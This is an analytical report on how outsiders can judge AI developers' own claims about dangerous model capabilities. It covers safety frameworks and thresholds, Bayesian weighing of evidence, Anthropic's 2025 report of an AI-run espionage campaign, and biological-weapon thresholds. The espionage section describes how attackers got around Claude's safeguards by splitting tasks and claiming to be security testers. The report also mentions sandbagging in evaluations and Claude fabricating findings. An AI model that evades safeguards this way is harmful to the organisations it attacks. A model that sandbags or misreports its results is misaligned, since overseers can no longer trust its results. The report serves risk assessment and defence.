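# AI developers' claims about their own models' capabilities, and how outsiders use them to judge misuse risk

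## What a capability claim is and how it enters a threat assessment

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) model can, cannot, or might be able to do something under stated conditions. The companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), regularly make such claims about abilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, chiefly breaking into computer systems and helping to produce biological or chemical weapons. Before a model's release, its developer is usually the only party that has worked with it at length, so governments, banks and security experts who must decide what to prepare for start from what the developer tells them.

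Most of the capability claims outsiders hear are self-reported, meaning that the developer both makes the claim and produced the evidence for it. This is no reason to dismiss them, since nobody else knows the model as well, but the developer also has a financial interest in what people believe. Outsiders use these claims in a threat assessment, a judgement of how likely and how severe misuse is. How much weight a claim deserves there depends a good deal on the document it comes from and on its exact wording.

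### The documents and their readers

Capability claims start in internal evaluations. At OpenAI, staff run automated tests on each model that the company's safety policy covers and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), that report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders that recommends what to do next. A separate Safeguards Report covers the protections planned for release. The group has to judge whether a model can ship, so it needs the unfavorable results as much as the favorable ones. Employees may ask for a summary, but the public normally sees neither report.

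The public gets a system card, a document in which the developer describes a model's capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. Researchers, business customers, regulators and journalists read it for different purposes. For major releases, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each area of danger and its reasons for deploying, but it reserves the right to redact or summarise to protect intellectual property or safety. A system card is therefore the developer's own selection from its internal record.

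Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which overlap with system cards but assess more broadly whether the benefits of the company's models, taken together, justify their dangers. It publishes one every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company's own experts draft the report, and the chief executive and a designated officer approve it. The public version must note each redaction, and at least 200 employees receive the full text, so a fair number of people could notice a false public statement. Outside review is a weaker check for now, because Anthropic commits to it only when its oversight trust asks or when a heavily redacted report covers models able to automate AI research.

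Announcements and press statements are written for customers, investors and reporters, and they can come out well before any system card. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI told the public about a worrying result in an upcoming model, Astra, one day after reaching its conclusion and based on a few days of testing. Such early notice gives defenders more time but little to examine.

A draft announcement is marketing text that a company intends to publish later, perhaps after more checking. When one leaks, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, readers can easily mistake it for an internal risk assessment because they were not supposed to see it yet. The draft is good evidence of what the company planned to announce, but much weaker evidence of what its testers found.

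Developers write some documents mainly for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

### Safety frameworks and thresholds

Much of the vocabulary in these documents comes from safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers tie levels of dangerous capability to safeguards. Anthropic issued the first in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

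A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that a framework names. OpenAI uses two, High and Critical. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through an existing route. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model reaches Critical when it opens a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks to attacking at scale, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws, of every severity, in many hardened real-world systems without human help.

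A model labeled High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one labeled Critical also needs them during development. Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model passes CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training produce known kinds of weapon with catastrophic potential. It passes CB-2, which concerns novel weapons, if it can replace the scarce, world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit.

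Outsiders usually want to know a model's uplift, which is how much better a person performs a harmful task with the model than with the other means available. OpenAI and Anthropic, however, measure against a past baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore pass a threshold in 2026 even if it gives its user little that a rival product would not.

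The thresholds are also imprecise. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, criticizes the High level for cybersecurity as vague and for relying on the word "automating", since AI might make human attackers far more effective well before it automates their work. The levels can change too. OpenAI was rewriting the whole policy by August 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. A claim that a model is "High" therefore needs a date and a framework version.

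### Four kinds of claim

Developers say that a model did something, that it can do it, that it cannot do it, or that they cannot rule it out. These claims need different evidence, even though they sound as if they differ only in how alarming they are.

A claim of the form "the model did X" describes an event. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Logs and traces left on the machines the model reached can confirm such a claim. The victim has records too, so this is the easiest kind of claim for outsiders to check. But a single event doesn't show how many attempts failed, how much help people gave, or whether the model could do it again against a better-defended target.

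A claim that a model can do X describes a repeatable ability and includes the conditions under which the model has it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* described a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". To test that claim, someone has to supply the same tools and access, set new tasks and count the successes.

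The usual flaw in a capability claim is a mismatch between the ability claimed and the task tested. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) suggests asking exactly what the developer is claiming, what it tested, and whether the two match. Its example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with doctorates answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It does little to support a claim of general graduate-level reasoning, because the test covers only three sciences and one format. Similarly, solving practice hacking exercises does not show that a model can break into a bank's live network while staff are monitoring it.

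Although a single success disproves the claim that a model cannot do X, no number of failures quite proves it, because the developer may not have tried hard enough. Elicitation means using prompting, tools, computing power and repeated attempts to draw out a model's best performance. OpenAI treats the result of any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Its testers are supposed to use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, at the highest settings, with the best supporting software available. They also have to allow for sandbagging, where a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use.

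Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in every 100 tries on average, with each try independent of the others. A developer that tries 100 times has about a 37% chance of seeing no successes (0.99^100), while an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to succeed at least once. A claim that a model cannot do a task is therefore only as reliable as the testing behind it. Readers should want to know how many attempts the developer made, with what tools, and whether the testers had more or fewer resources than a serious attacker would.

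*We cannot rule out X* is the hardest claim to interpret, because it describes the developer's evidence at least as much as the model. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), for example, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. A developer that then treats such a model as past the threshold is making a precautionary designation, which means that it applies the safeguards without having shown that the model has the ability. The same wording would be true of a model just short of the threshold and of one that nobody had tested. To tell these cases apart, readers need to know what result prompted the statement and what result would have let the company rule the ability out. OpenAI cited strong performance in preliminary tests but gave no scores. The natural next step is more testing, which should either show that the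 model can do X or make it more plausible that it cannot.

### From capability to misuse risk

A model's capability is only one part of misuse risk, even when the claim about it is well supported. An assessor also has to know who has access to the model, what attackers want and already have, and how strong the defences are.

Access to the same model can vary widely. A developer may offer it only to vetted users, sell it to everyone through a service that refuses dangerous requests and monitors for abuse, or publish its weights, the numerical values that make up the model, for anyone to download and alter. Someone who steals the weights of even the most restricted model can use them much as if they had been published, which is why both companies' frameworks include security controls as well as rules for users.

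Misuse risk also depends on the attacker. Expert advice can help a novice a lot, but it helps a military intelligence service less if the service already employs experts. Some groups that could cause mass harm do not want to. Anthropic also distinguishes absolute risk, which remains after its own safeguards, from marginal risk, which its models add given that other developers' models exist. If four models already have a dangerous skill, a fifth may add little marginal risk even though the absolute risk is large. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a significant absolute risk even where its own contribution is small.

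Other defences, such as up-to-date software, staff who notice an intrusion, backups and disease surveillance, have nothing to do with the model.

ANY capability claim can be true without changing the risk of misuse. Suppose a developer announces that its new model can break into any computer running a certain old version of an office program in ten minutes, and independent testers confirm it. But the flaw has been public for years, a free tool exploits it just as fast, and the banks that used the program have all installed the fix. The model then gives attackers no uplift, because they could already break into the remaining machines, and the banks are as safe as before. If the flaw were new and had no fix, the same claim would describe an emergency for the banks.

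No single party has all the information needed to judge misuse risk. The developer knows the model and controls most of the access to it. Intelligence agencies know more about attackers, and a bank knows which of its own systems are out of date. A developer's claims about what its model can do are based on its own tests, but its claims about how dangerous the world has become as a result also depend on facts that others know better.

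### Reasons to overstate and to understate

Impressive claims attract customers and investors and get a company's executives a hearing from politicians. Salaudeen and colleagues observe that claims based on benchmark results increasingly influence regulation, investment and deployment. They add that developers can overstate capabilities without meaning to. General-purpose models have no single job to be tested on, so developers test for abstract skills such as "reasoning" and then assume that the result applies to practical work.

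The opposite incentive, to understate capabilities, comes largely from the safety frameworks. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it can sell a model found to be High, and a finding of Critical could stop development and bring in regulators. The company's leadership makes the final decision on the advice of an internal committee, which weighs the test results using what the framework calls "holistic judgment". Delay puts a company at a disadvantage when rivals do not wait, and OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, argues for shared standards partly so that companies are not penalized for being more cautious.

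Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) note in *Audit Cards* that companies undergoing evaluation, in AI as in other industries, have strong incentives to game audits and influence how the results are reported. A developer rarely needs to lie outright to do this, because it can test a little less thoroughly, choose a more favorable benchmark, or leave out how much access the outside testers had.

A warning of danger can serve both interests at once. A company that says its model may be too dangerous to release is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. The warning also makes the company look responsible, which may help it argue that it can be trusted with lighter supervision, or that the law should require its competitors to take the precautions it already takes. The warning may still be true, but a company without a dangerous model could publish the same one for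 publicity, so readers have to judge how much weight to give it.

### How far a claim should move belief

Probability theory has a rule for this. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds are the probability that a statement is true divided by the probability that it is false. Prior odds are the odds before considering new evidence, and posterior odds are the odds after. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the statement is true divided by its probability if the statement is false.

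As an illustration, suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous ability, perhaps because of how earlier models performed. The odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. The developer then claims that the model has the ability. Given what the company stands to gain, the outsider estimates that it would make this claim 90% of the time if it were true and 45% of the time if it were false. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.45 = 2, so the claim doubles the odds to 0.5, a probability of about 33%.

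In a hypothetical group of 100 such models, 20 have the ability, and developers announce it for 18 of them. The other 80 lack it, but developers announce it for 36 of them anyway. Of the 54 announcements, 18 are true, or one in three.

If an independent tester then finds the ability, using a test that is ten times as likely to be positive when the ability is real as when it isn't, the odds go from 0.5 to 5 and the outsider's belief rises to 83%. This result changes the outsider's belief much more than the developer's claim did, though the developer surely knows more about the model, because the weight of each report depends on how much less likely it would be if the model lacked the ability. Multiplying the odds by 10 also assumes that the test provides independent evidence. If the tester only reviewed the developer's results, a ratio of 10 would be far too high.

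If the developer would make the claim, say, 90% of the time whether or not it is true, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 ÷ 0.90 = 1. The outsider's estimate of the probability that the claim is true therefore stays at 20%. The claim may still be true, but the fact that the developer made it is not evidence that it is.

A developer's silence is also evidence about its model. With the original figures, 46 of the 100 developers announce nothing, and only two of their models have the ability, so silence should lower an outsider's estimate that a model has it from 20% to about 4%. This holds only if developers with a dangerous model are keen to talk about it. If reaching a capability threshold would delay a launch, many of them will keep quiet, and silence will provide little reassurance.

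### Costly signals

Statements that are easy to make whether or not they are true have a ratio close to 1, so outsiders look for acts that support the claim. A costly signal is an act that would be expensive for someone whose claim was false. It rarely occurs when the claim is false, which raises the ratio. If 60% of companies with a truly dangerous model would hold it back from sale, but only 10% of those with a harmless one would give up the revenue, then holding back has a ratio of 6, enough to raise the 20% prior to 60%. But companies also hold products back for other reasons, such as running costs or because the product isn't ready. If 40% of those with a harmless model would hold it back, the ratio falls to 1.5 and belief reaches only 27%.

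In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI reports that it paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. In its November 2026 statement, OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That cost is also self-reported, and outsiders could estimate it only if they knew what the company would otherwise have trained and sold. The pause is also imprecise evidence about capabilities, because it suggests that the company's leaders took some danger seriously but doesn't show that a model has a particular skill.

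OpenAI also published a record of its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts what comes next in a text, and noted that the figures were commercially sensitive. Publishing them is a real sacrifice if they are accurate. But the figures come from the company's internal code and outsiders cannot verify them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by the news site TechCrunch.

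An admission that triggers a company's own restrictions is more persuasive. When OpenAI declares a model Critical, it takes on duties that it could have avoided by testing less or keeping quiet, and a company that only wanted attention could find easier ways to get it. However, the company writes the policy that imposes these duties and can change it. Giving the model to independent testers who are free to publish avoids that weakness. An honest developer gives up little beyond time and some confidentiality, while a developer making a false claim can expect the testers to expose it.

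## Anthropic's 2025 report of an espionage campaign run largely by AI

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic announced that hackers had used Claude Code, a tool that lets its Claude model write and run programs, to break into companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign, which targeted roughly 30 organisations, to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002.

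Anthropic named no victims and published no logs, so most readers had to rely on the company's account, even though claims about what a model did are usually the easiest for outsiders to check.

### The operation as Anthropic described it

Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it worked out the extent of the operation, closed the accounts it found and notified affected organisations. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries.

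The hackers chose the targets and built a program that split each operation into small tasks, handed them to many copies of Claude and kept track of the results. Each task looked harmless by itself, and the hackers told Claude that they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Claude then mapped networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. A human operator approved the move from looking around to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take.

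Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Most of the attempts failed. The company confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but gave no exact number in its report. The news aggregator Particle.news reported four in a headline, which would be about 13% of the targets.

Anthropic also admitted that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported credentials that didn't work and presented public information as a discovery, so the hackers had to check everything it told them. The admission makes the report somewhat more believable, since a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have left it out. But in a shorter web post with the same title, Anthropic wrote only that Claude "occasionally" made such errors, which made the problem seem rarer than its investigators had found.

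### Whether the campaign happened

The targeted organisations and the authorities Anthropic says it worked with could confirm that the campaign happened. Anthropic did not publish indicators of compromise, which security companies normally include in such reports. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's machines or the digital fingerprints of its files, that other defenders could have used to look for signs of the campaign themselves.

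The most common complaint was that the report lacked indicators of compromise. Toby Murray, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that without indicators, an organisation can't tell whether the same hackers attacked it too. He pointed out that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and its foreign partners had published detailed indicators for other Chinese espionage. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that in terms of actionable intelligence "there's nothing in the report", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. An offensive security specialist known as djnn complained that Anthropic had not even said which tools the hackers used or what kind of information they took. The Stack's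 *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, which quoted djnn, compared Anthropic with the security firm Volexity. A month earlier, Volexity had reported that a group with suspected links to China was using language models, and it had published indicators.

Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that Anthropic had shared its indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop that the company did not want to share them with the public, but he gave no reason in his published remarks.

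Private sharing is still a useful check. If Klein's account is right, people at several other companies, including competitors of Anthropic, could have noticed if the campaign were an invention. Anthropic also told its customers, by disclosing the campaign, that hackers had got around Claude's safeguards, so it is hard to believe that it made the whole thing up. But the other companies could not tell from a list of suspicious addresses how much of the work Claude did, so private sharing is much weaker evidence for the more striking parts of the account.

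### Who was behind it

Anthropic stated the Chinese link as a fact in its full report and with "high confidence" in the web post, but gave no reasons in either. Klein later cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state hackers, and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also worked from about nine to six, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that they had also kept Chinese lunch breaks.

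Working hours are better evidence of where people live than of who employs them, and a careful hacker can fake them. The overlap in infrastructure is probably better evidence, but Anthropic has not published it, and Klein said there was more that he could not reveal. GTG-1002 is Anthropic's own label, and the company did not match it to any group that other security firms track under another name. A match would have let them compare findings. The Express Tribune reported that China denied involvement, but it would presumably do so whether or not it was involved.

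Some experts found the choice of Claude odd. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, argued that Chinese state hackers would be more likely to build their own tools, since an American AI company would probably catch them. She suggested that they may have wanted the publicity, as a message to Washington. Graham gave a simpler explanation, that American models are the best available. He credited this to limits on exports of advanced chips to China and urged Congress to keep them. His explanation is plausible, but Anthropic was also using the Chinese link to argue for a policy it wanted, which is another reason to want evidence from somebody else.

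### What 80 to 90% means

Only Anthropic and the hackers have the records needed to work out how independently Claude operated. Anthropic says its figure of 80 to 90% comes from "operational tempo, request volumes, and activity patterns", but it has not published a count or a formula. It has also been inconsistent about what the percentage measures. In the full report it is Claude's share of "tactical operations", in the web post its share of "the campaign", and in Graham's spoken testimony its share of the work that humans previously had to do.

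Klein told CyberScoop that people built the framework, and that this was the hardest part of the system. A percentage of tactical work done by AI does not include that effort.

Two examples in Anthropic's report show that how independent Claude appears depends on the measure used. In one, Claude spends one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spends two to ten minutes on review. In the other, Claude spends two to six hours on a database, and the person spends five to twenty minutes. Measured by time alone, the human share is between 1% and 14%, which would make Claude look even more independent than Anthropic claims. But those minutes included the decision to break in. In the web post, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign, and it published nothing that shows how well Claude would have done without those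 decisions.

Anthropic originally wrote in its web post that Claude made thousands of requests per second at the peak of the attack. The next day the company corrected this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", a rate lower by a factor of hundreds or more. The error matters because Anthropic had argued that the operation's tempo "proves" that the model was working autonomously. A person at a keyboard couldn't make several requests a second, but an ordinary script easily could. The speed therefore shows that the operation was automated, but not how much of the decision-making was Claude's and how much the hackers had written into their framework beforehand.

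Outside experts disagreed about the figure mostly because they could not examine it. Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, told Live Science that the operation looked more like advanced automation than true autonomy (*Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*). Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many details credible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated its case. Klein conceded to CyberScoop that the attack was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", a more modest description than some in his company's report.

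Critics also objected that the hackers' tools were ordinary. Anthropic agrees, and wrote that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source programs that security testers use every day. People disagree about whether this makes the campaign less important. Mitrokotsa argued that existing frameworks and scripts could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves "trivial" but found it worrying that a model had largely coordinated them.

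Both sides are arguing about uplift. Klein and Graham estimated that the operation would have taken about ten people without AI, though Graham called the figure preliminary. Neither compared Claude with a skilled operator using conventional automation, which is the comparison that matters most if the alternative was a good set of scripts. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but made much the same point, that nobody outside could tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which standard tools could have done. Anthropic could do much to settle this by giving independent investigators the complete logs of one successful intrusion.

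### Whether it was the first

Anthropic wrote that it believed the campaign to be the first documented large-scale cyberattack without substantial human intervention. Nobody can prove that an attack was the first of its kind, because earlier ones may have gone unnoticed, but one earlier example would disprove the claim. Anthropic's wording limits which examples count. It excludes Volexity's case, in which a group used language models to assist with its work, and the extortion cases Anthropic reported in the summer of 2025, in which people directed the operations. It also excludes a framework that New York University researchers built that year to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, because that was an experiment.

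The claim has so many qualifications that it may well be right, but it depends on the disputed level of autonomy. If Claude was mostly following a script, the campaign was one more case of hackers using AI to work faster. Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude, so it would not know about a similar campaign that used another company's model unless someone published a report of it.

### How Congress used the account

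Politicians took up the story before anyone had settled these questions. When Senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun accused Anthropic of trying to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta had its own interest in the dispute because it published open models. Even if Anthropic had such a motive, that would not show that any particular detail in its report was false.

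On 26 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify. Eleven of the 12 footnotes in its letter cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article about the same disclosure. The committee included Anthropic's admission that Claude had made things up, and attributed most of the details to Anthropic. But it stated as its own conclusion that the incident "demonstrates" what a capable state-sponsored group can now do with American AI. It cited no intelligence agency, victim or independent investigator for this claim.

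The committee described the operation more cautiously than Anthropic did, calling it "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous" in the title of its press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025). Axios called it the first documented AI-orchestrated cyberattack in *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack* (2025), without saying that this was Anthropic's belief.

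Graham testified in Amodei's place on 17 December, according to the transcript, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He was under oath, which makes a deliberate falsehood riskier, but he was still speaking for Anthropic. He added some useful facts: Anthropic had needed up to two weeks to detect the campaign after the first confirmed attack, and the hackers had used no fundamentally new techniques.

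Other speakers went further than he did. Representative Seth Magaziner called it the first known AI-powered attack by the Chinese government "against our country" and used it to argue against selling advanced Nvidia chips to China. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, cited Anthropic's report when he wrote in his testimony that the hackers had gone after multiple targets across the United States, but Anthropic had not reported this. Graham's written testimony described the targets as "foreign governments and global companies", which could include American firms but does not identify any.

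Google had separately found hackers using malicious programs that call on language models during an attack, for instance to rewrite their own code and avoid detection. Royal Hansen, a security executive at Google, described this development as "still nascent". The finding supports Anthropic's broader warning that attackers were giving AI a more active role, but it doesn't confirm anything about GTG-1002.

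The immediate effect on policy was small. Witnesses asked for better ways for AI companies to share information about threats with the government and with one another, and the chairman of the cybersecurity subcommittee suggested it might form a working group, according to Axios.

### Evidence from 2026

Anthropic's later findings fit its warning, though they come from the same company as the original claim. Its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking operator who used AI to automate espionage against Ukrainian and other European governments. This time Anthropic tied the group to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a well-known Russian espionage group, which gives other investigators something to check its attribution against. CyberScoop reported that the report's cases ran from December 2025 to August 2026 and that Anthropic had picked them as the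 most notable it had found, so they can't show how common such attacks have become.

OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026, which is better evidence that AI can break into real systems with little human direction. The breach makes Anthropic's account more plausible, but those models were newer, and their success doesn't show how much Claude did on its own ten months earlier.

The general warning has therefore held up better than the details of the case that made it famous. The campaign very likely took place, given how many outsiders Anthropic says it informed. The Chinese link is plausible, but the best evidence for it remains private. The 80 to 90% figure still rests entirely on Anthropic's word, and a threat assessment should not use it as a measurement of what Claude could do alone.

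## Biological weapons: precautionary warnings and a randomised trial

Claims about biological weapons are harder for outsiders to check than claims about hacking, because nobody can let a volunteer build a weapon to test whether a model helps. Developers rely instead on question sets, written exercises and expert opinion. In 2025, the two largest developers began to conclude that they could no longer rule out that their models could help someone build a biological weapon.

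### The first precautionary designations

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards it had not used for any earlier model. They include programs called classifiers that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests about biology and chemistry, as well as tighter security against theft of the model. Anthropic's policy required these safeguards for a model past the threshold it now calls CB-1, which concerns known weapons and people with basic training.

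Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Opus 4 covers ten kinds of test, including virology questions and red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In one trial, volunteers wrote a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had passed the threshold, but did not conclude that it had. The trial measured only the plan, and making a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

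OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In April, OpenAI had described its models as on the cusp of this ability. In July it wrote that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could give a novice such help, but was taking a precautionary approach. The evidence it had came mostly from its own tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting.

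Both statements count as some evidence, because each company adopted safeguards it could have avoided by calling its tests inconclusive. A year later, OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra's hacking abilities.

### A threshold that changed between two models

Anthropic has kept nearly the same wording for CB-1 since Opus 4. The company treats its recent leading models as having CB-1 capabilities but says it is hard to be sure whether any of them does.

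CB-2 covers novel weapons and better-equipped groups, and Anthropic has changed its wording more. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially uplift moderately resourced state programs, according to its version history (Anthropic, 2026). By 7 April 2026, the date of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model passed CB-2 if it could "significantly help threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, to make and use weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19.

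Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that under "a very literal reading" of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave such groups significant help by making them more productive in general. Anthropic said it had meant much stronger help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and would probably revise the policy to say so.

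Anthropic's argument was reasonable, since a search engine also makes a weapons team more productive, and a threshold that ordinary office tools pass is useless for deciding when to add safeguards. But the company judged Mythos Preview by what it had meant the policy to say rather than by the published wording. An outsider who had read only the policy could reasonably have expected the opposite result.

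The revision of 26 May 2026 set the present test, whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, illustrates the terms with a well-resourced team that might have millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs. Without the model, the team would need to recruit from a pool of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists. The weapon need only have the potential to be as bad as COVID-19, whereas the April text required far worse. This makes the new threshold easier to meet on the scale of harm, although the kind of help required makes it harder to meet.

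### Significant uplift below the threshold

Two weeks after the revision, on 9 June, Anthropic released one new model in two forms. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and that the model does not cross CB-2.

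Under the May wording, the two statements are consistent. Suppose a well-funded team has nearly all the skills it needs. A model that gets through months of reading in days and catches some mistakes could raise the team's chance of success considerably. If the project would still fail without one particular specialist, the model hasn't replaced that person and stays below CB-2. Under the April wording, the statements would have been much harder to reconcile, because "significantly uplift" and "significantly help" mean nearly the same thing. The April text also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19, though, and Anthropic's June statement doesn't give a scale.

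The timing makes it look as if Anthropic changed the rule to suit the model. In its favor, the company had announced the change in April, and the new text is close to the standard it had already applied to Mythos Preview. Outsiders cannot tell whether early results from Mythos 5 influenced the revision. Even under the new wording, Anthropic put Mythos 5 near the border and called its decision "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models.

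The April evidence had been fairly reassuring. More than a dozen experts rated, on a scale from 0 to 4, how much Mythos Preview would help someone trying to cause a biological catastrophe. The median was 2, which meant it saved an expert meaningful time, and nobody gave it a 4. Anthropic would have treated 4s from a third of the experts as a sign of plausible CB-2 ability. In a separate trial, biologists wrote plans for a difficult laboratory task that other scientists had already published. The twelve who used Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors out of a possible 18, compared with 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

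Some of these ratings may be too high. Several experts found the model most helpful in areas they knew least about, and one cautioned that people may miss its errors outside their own field.

In June, the strongest evidence for CB-2 came from an exercise on a beneficial problem, protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using language models, and all six pairs had Mythos 5. Two of the three pairs without a specialist beat all the pairs that had one. Graders estimated that the 16 hours of work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

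Anthropic took this as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. It may have, but there were only six pairs, and all of them used the model. The exercise therefore cannot show how big the specialists' advantage would have been without it, and the time saved is the graders' guess.

Anthropic gave two main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the threshold. The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers thought were new, and its strategic judgment was poor. It carried out plans containing flaws it had already identified, and experts repeatedly had to make it withdraw optimistic designs. Five teams used it to plan a catastrophic attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

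Anthropic also relied on the broader beliefs that AI generally does worse at real work than in tests, and that getting the best out of a model still takes a good deal of expertise. Both are plausible, but the company's biological tests of Mythos 5 did not establish either. Anthropic couldn't check in a laboratory whether the model's designs would work, so these beliefs could have had a considerable effect on the outcome.

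The policy's definition of CB-2 also doesn't specify how many kinds of expert a model has to replace. The threshold describes a team that would otherwise have to recruit one world-class expert, and Anthropic thinks that Mythos 5 may already be able to replace such experts "in a few areas". The model might therefore be past CB-2 for a team that lacks an expert in one of those areas, but not for a team that lacks a different kind of expert.

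Anthropic had also changed how it handles doubt. In 2025, it treated Opus 4 as past the lower threshold because it could not rule that out. Its February 2026 policy moved away from sorting test results into those that rule a capability in and those that rule it out. Anthropic now makes an overall judgment, and it can judge a model near the CB-2 threshold to be below it.

Anthropic was more cautious with Mythos 5 than the label required. It added classifiers to Fable 5 that detect advanced biology requests and, in Anthropic's apps, pass them to an older, weaker model. It also planned to give only vetted users access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Anthropic favored broad coverage over precision to launch sooner, so the classifiers will probably block some legitimate researchers too. These restrictions suggest that Anthropic believes its own warning, since it would otherwise have little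 reason to annoy paying customers.

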